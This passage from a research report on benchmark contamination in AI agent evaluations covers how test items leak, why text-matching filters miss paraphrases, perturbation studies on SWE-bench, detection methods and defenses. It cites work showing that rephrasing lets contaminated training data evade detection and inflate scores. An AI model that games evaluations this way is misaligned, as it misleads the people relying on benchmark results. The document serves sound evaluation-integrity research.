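**Public release** is the most obvious route. Zhuang and colleagues put ToolQA's data and code on GitHub, and the templates that GSM-Symbolic derives from GSM8K are also there. *LPDS* (2026) reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates with longer lists of names and objects, creating more variants of the same 100 problems. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, points out that task descriptions, tests, successful solutions and records of agents' runs can all enter later training data.

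**Prompts to a commercial model** expose benchmark items to its provider before they are published. GeoLLM-QA gave GPT-4 its templates and database schemas to generate the questions, then gave it the questions to solve. Every later test of a hosted model also sends the questions to that model's provider. Whether any of this text reaches a training set depends on the provider's terms.

**Training sets from a similar pipeline** can accidentally contain near-copies of benchmark problems. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated for training other models. Yang and colleagues found that it contained rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%) in HumanEval, a coding test. One asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n, a problem that a generator could easily produce without having seen HumanEval. The risk is greater for an agent benchmark if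 the training set uses the same tools, database schemas and generator model.

Some studies reuse templates across training and evaluation by design. *Mem-π* (2026), a study of memory for agents, uses 20 random seeds per template for training and 10 different seeds for evaluation, so the exact test items are new but their templates also appear in training.

**Retrieval at test time** gives an agent similar solved tasks without changing the model. GeoLLM-Squad, by Lee and colleagues, searches a "training set" of solved prompts for one like the current task and shows it to the agent with the tools that solved it. A second search finds a similar workflow and the agents it involved. In the printed example, the query is for areas in Brisbane that need crop rotation. The retrieved prompt is about crop areas in Sydney and names the tool low_ndvi_clusters(), and the retrieved workflow is about Melbourne.

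Lee and colleagues describe this training set as precompiled but don't report how it relates to the 2,000 test tasks that GPT-4o generated, or whether the two share templates. Retrieval probably doesn't explain GeoLLM-Squad's 17-point lead, because the competing systems also had it, and the two kinds together raised the correctness rates of three of them by only 1.8 to 3.9 points. The effect on particular tasks could be much larger. One competitor's accuracy on land-cover classification rose from 33.9% to 85.8% when it gained access to similar workflows. GeoLLM-Squad's results all include retrieval, so its score without similar examples is unknown.

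In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested how much an agent's gain from memory depends on tasks sharing templates. Their GPT-4 agent worked through WebArena's 812 tasks one after another and saved routines from attempts that a model judged successful. It completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 15.0% for a similar agent without memory, a gain of 20.5 points. They then kept only one task per template, so that no routine could come from another task with the same template. The gain fell to 12.7 points (33.2% with memory, 20.5% without).

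At face value, about eight points of the original gain came from shared templates. But the 15.0% figure doesn't fit the published rates for the five websites, which range from 14.8% to 25.5% and average 19.3%. With 19.3% as the baseline, the eight points shrink to between three and four. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from routines that also work on other templates, at least for this 2024 agent.

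### Guidance written from ToolQA's templates

An experiment in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much knowing the templates helps an agent. The paper studies "skills", which are written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. It includes 14 skills for ToolQA, one for the easy questions and one for the hard questions in each of seven subject areas. A language model drafted each skill from the tool descriptions, the data schema, the question templates in ToolQA's published code, and all the questions and answers for that subject area and difficulty.

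Experts then revised the drafts. They replaced examples that came from the benchmark, removed benchmark-specific constants, and tried to leave the agent with real work to do. The finished flight skill explains that "AA2319" means carrier AA and flight number 2319, which need separate filters, and that the table stores 21:43 as 2143.0. The skill for hard calendar questions warns that the search tool returns only three passages, so the agent has to process the whole file with Python to count all the events on a date.

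| Model | ToolQA score without the skill | With the correct skill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.6% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 29.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.9% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.4% | 52.3% |

Skills raise scores by about 16 points on average, and the smallest Qwen model with a skill outscored the largest one without. Neither result required a memorized answer. The skills describe procedures, so most of the gain would presumably remain if the slot values changed.

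The experiment wasn't designed to measure contamination, and the gain doesn't come only from seeing the templates, because much of the guidance is ordinary documentation that someone could write from the data and tools alone. A second set of skills, written by people who had never seen the templates or questions, would separate the effect of this documentation from that of seeing the templates. The models also received the skills in the prompt, and training on the same text might have a larger or smaller effect.

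Su and colleagues published the skills, so the skills can now leak into training data too. When Qwen3-32B had to choose one of 50 skills retrieved from a library of 26,262, it still scored 44.1%, nine points more than without a skill.

### Why filters miss paraphrases

Developers usually remove benchmark items from training data by looking for shared text. The filter for GPT-3 matched runs of 13 words, and the one for GPT-4 matched strings of 50 characters. The first sentence of the Ancona question has 13 words. If a training document has the same sentence with Bergen in place of Ancona, the longest shared run is 12 words, and a 13-word filter misses it. A 10-word filter would catch that variant, but not the paraphrase that begins "Show me on the map", which shares at most four consecutive words with the original.

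Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with pairs of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A 10-word filter had F1 scores between 0.82 and 1 on unaltered copies, but scored 0 on rephrased copies in all three subjects tested. A two-stage method did better, with F1 scores of at least 0.94 on the English rephrasings. In this method, an embedding search finds the most similar training texts, and GPT-4 decides whether each is a rephrased test item.

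They also trained models on rephrased test questions to see how much the missed copies could matter. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. That is close to a worst case, because the training data contained a rephrased version of the test. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) used a smaller share of benchmark samples, 2% or 10% of the training data. Training on rephrased samples still raised scores, and the rephrasing left the detection methods no better than random guessing.

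*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies in the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training sets. A text counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

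MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list, which appear in many programming tutorials, so the 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The simplest templates in an agent benchmark would also have duplicates by chance, but an unusual combination of tools is less likely to.

Training on semantic duplicates of some benchmark items can raise accuracy on items without duplicates, and this result matters more for template families. Spiesberger and colleagues split the reasoning benchmark MuSR into halves of 125 items and wrote four semantic duplicates of each item in one half. They mixed these 500 duplicates into 10,000 training examples. For all three models tested, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data.

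Each item's share of the training data matched a rate estimated for MBPP, but the duplicates together made up 5% of the data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The effect also varied by benchmark. In a separate experiment on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Training on leaked relatives can therefore raise scores on unseen items, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each agent benchmark.

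### What happens when researchers rewrite the tasks

If a model has memorized a benchmark, it should do worse when the surface details of the tasks change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range for the variants. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then the strongest general model, and larger for several small models.

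Memorization would explain this pattern, but so would the originals being slightly easier by chance. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to contain easier numbers, most of the models' scores could rise together. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the templates have been public since then, so a model tested today on a new variant may have trained on its template.

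The strongest recent evidence on agents comes from software repair. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from popular open-source projects, and their fixes are public. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting results on it because of contamination, and Anthropic screened it for signs of memorization before reporting Claude Opus 4.7's scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models could recall the paths of relevant files up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on other projects. File paths are often easy to guess, so the figure for other projects serves as a baseline.

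Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first checked what models had memorized. The models received each bug description a little at a time, without access to the code, and people checked their output for details that the prompt had not yet given. Each model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% its output included parts of the actual fix or its tests.

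They then rewrote the tasks in four ways without changing what the code does, and ran agents on both versions:

| Change | Fall in success rate (three models) |
|---|---|
| Reword the bug description | 0 to 2.0 points |
| Rename the project's files, functions and classes | 6.0 to 7.4 points |
| Reorder definitions within files | 0.8 to 3.4 points |
| Rewrite the code near the bug | 1.2 to 2.8 points |
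| All four | 6.0 to 11.2 points |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it on 300 tasks they had selected for strong evidence of leakage. Paraphrasing only the request would have revealed almost none of the effect, so tests that only reword an agent benchmark's questions can miss contamination.

The renaming might also have made the code harder to understand. "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite", which describes a set of database results less well. As a control, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both before and after the changes.

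This control supports the memorization explanation but can't prove it. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, because the changes increased it by 76% on the old tasks but by only 8% on the new ones, as one would expect if the agent had already been familiar with the old projects.

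SWE-bench's tasks come from individual bugs rather than templates, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a benchmark like GeoLLM-QA. But tool names, dataset names and database schemas stay the same in every item of such a benchmark, just as file and function names do in a software project, so an agent may become familiar with them even if it has never seen a particular question.

### Detecting leakage

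Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they have to infer leakage from its behavior.

The simplest test for leakage is to remove the tools. Without them, ChatGPT in 2023 correctly answered 5.6% of ToolQA's easy questions and 2.0% of its hard ones. Most of its correct answers to easy questions came from two of the eight subject areas. It scored 26% on the GSM8K math problems and 15% on questions about businesses listed on Yelp, but averaged 0.7% on the other six. Zhuang and colleagues had chosen math problems that ChatGPT failed, so the 26% score shows that a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't answer a question.

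A no-tool test measures how many answers a model can get from memory, reasoning or guessing. It can't detect a memorized procedure, since a model that knows every step still needs a tool to read the flight table. It also can't detect leakage in tasks that change something, such as moving a map, because an agent can't do them without tools. For those tasks, a builder could ask the model to complete a partly revealed question or list the reference calls, much as Chen and colleagues did with bug descriptions.

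Comparing a model's scores on old items with its scores on new ones from the same templates isolates memorization of specific items, provided the new values don't change the difficulty. Comparing scores on templates the model may have seen with scores on private templates also captures the effect of knowing the procedure, but the private templates may be harder. Testing a reference model that could not have trained on the benchmark, such as one released before it, helps correct for this difference in difficulty.

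Suppose two models have these (invented) scores:

| Items | Model under test | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Published items | 80% | 50% |
| New values in published templates | 72% | 50% |
| Private templates | 60% | 45% |

The model under test loses 8 points when the values change and the reference model loses none, so the estimate for item-level memorization is 8 points. On private templates, the model under test loses another 12 points and the reference model loses 5, so the estimate for template-level memorization is 12 − 5 = 7 points. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is more plausible when their abilities are similar.

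The first estimate is much more precise than the second because the old and new items share their templates, so differences between templates cancel out. The second estimate compares 12 published templates with 13 private ones, and success rates vary between templates with a standard deviation of 28 points. Its standard error for a single model is therefore 28 × √(1/12 + 1/13), or about 11 points, so a benchmark with 25 templates could detect only very large effects with the second comparison.

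Other tests look at the solutions. *SWE Atlas* compared agents' successful code changes with the original ones and found little similarity. This is evidence against copying, though the agents may still have been familiar with the project. *Cross-Context Verification* compares a model's answers across separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized solution will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. This works poorly for short tool sequences, because if a task has only one sensible solution, a competent agent will produce it every time.

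Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. If a new model improves on the main benchmark but not the second, leakage is one possible reason. The second benchmark must be easy enough for an improvement to show. The one they used as a control for MuSR was too hard, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

### Defenses and what they cost

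A builder can publish items but keep the templates and code private. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) notes that MGSM-Pro, a multilingual math benchmark, does this. Keeping them private prevents others from generating unlimited practice items, but a few items from one template are often enough to reconstruct it. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the code, and outside audits have found many mistakes in published benchmarks.

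**Values generated at test time.** *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in coding agents, inserts random tokens when the test runs, so no earlier document can contain them. A template-generated benchmark could draw new places and dates for each round of testing. A program would have to compute the reference answers, since nobody would have time to review them, and every agent in a comparison would need the same random seed. New values prevent agents from memorizing individual items, but the procedure for solving them stays the same. *DreamBench-SWE* warns that its protection fails if someone discloses the private test files or accidentally leaves them where the agent can read them.

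*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) uses a secure test environment that prevents agents from retrieving solutions during the test, but it acknowledges that this doesn't stop memorization during training.

**Holding out whole templates** is the only defense here that deals with memorized procedures. Every item from a held-out template has to stay private, including its paraphrases and perturbed versions. The main drawback is lower precision. If a builder holds out 5 of 25 templates, the standard error of the score on them is about 12.5 points, assuming the same spread of 28 points. Holding out 20 templates would reduce it to about 6. Each test of a hosted model also exposes the held-out items to its provider, so the builder needs a supply of new templates.

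A marker string is a unique random code that a benchmark builder puts in every published file. Model developers can search for it and drop those files from their training data, and a model that can complete the code has probably seen them. Adding one takes little effort, but it keeps the files out of training data only if developers filter for it. It is also lost when someone copies the questions without the code or has a model paraphrase them.

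A benchmark builder can choose a provider whose terms rule out training on prompts and require deleting them after a fixed time. A provider may offer one of these terms without the other. Such terms may cost more or limit the choice of models, and an outsider can't easily verify that a provider keeps to them. Running an open-weight generator on the builder's own computers avoids sending the questions to a provider during generation, but testing a closed model still requires sending them.

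For a benchmark with about a hundred templates, a reasonable compromise would be to publish most of them with their code, so that others can find errors, and keep about 20 private. The builder would generate new values for both groups at each round of testing and report the two scores separately. A builder with only 25 templates has to write more before splitting them this way.
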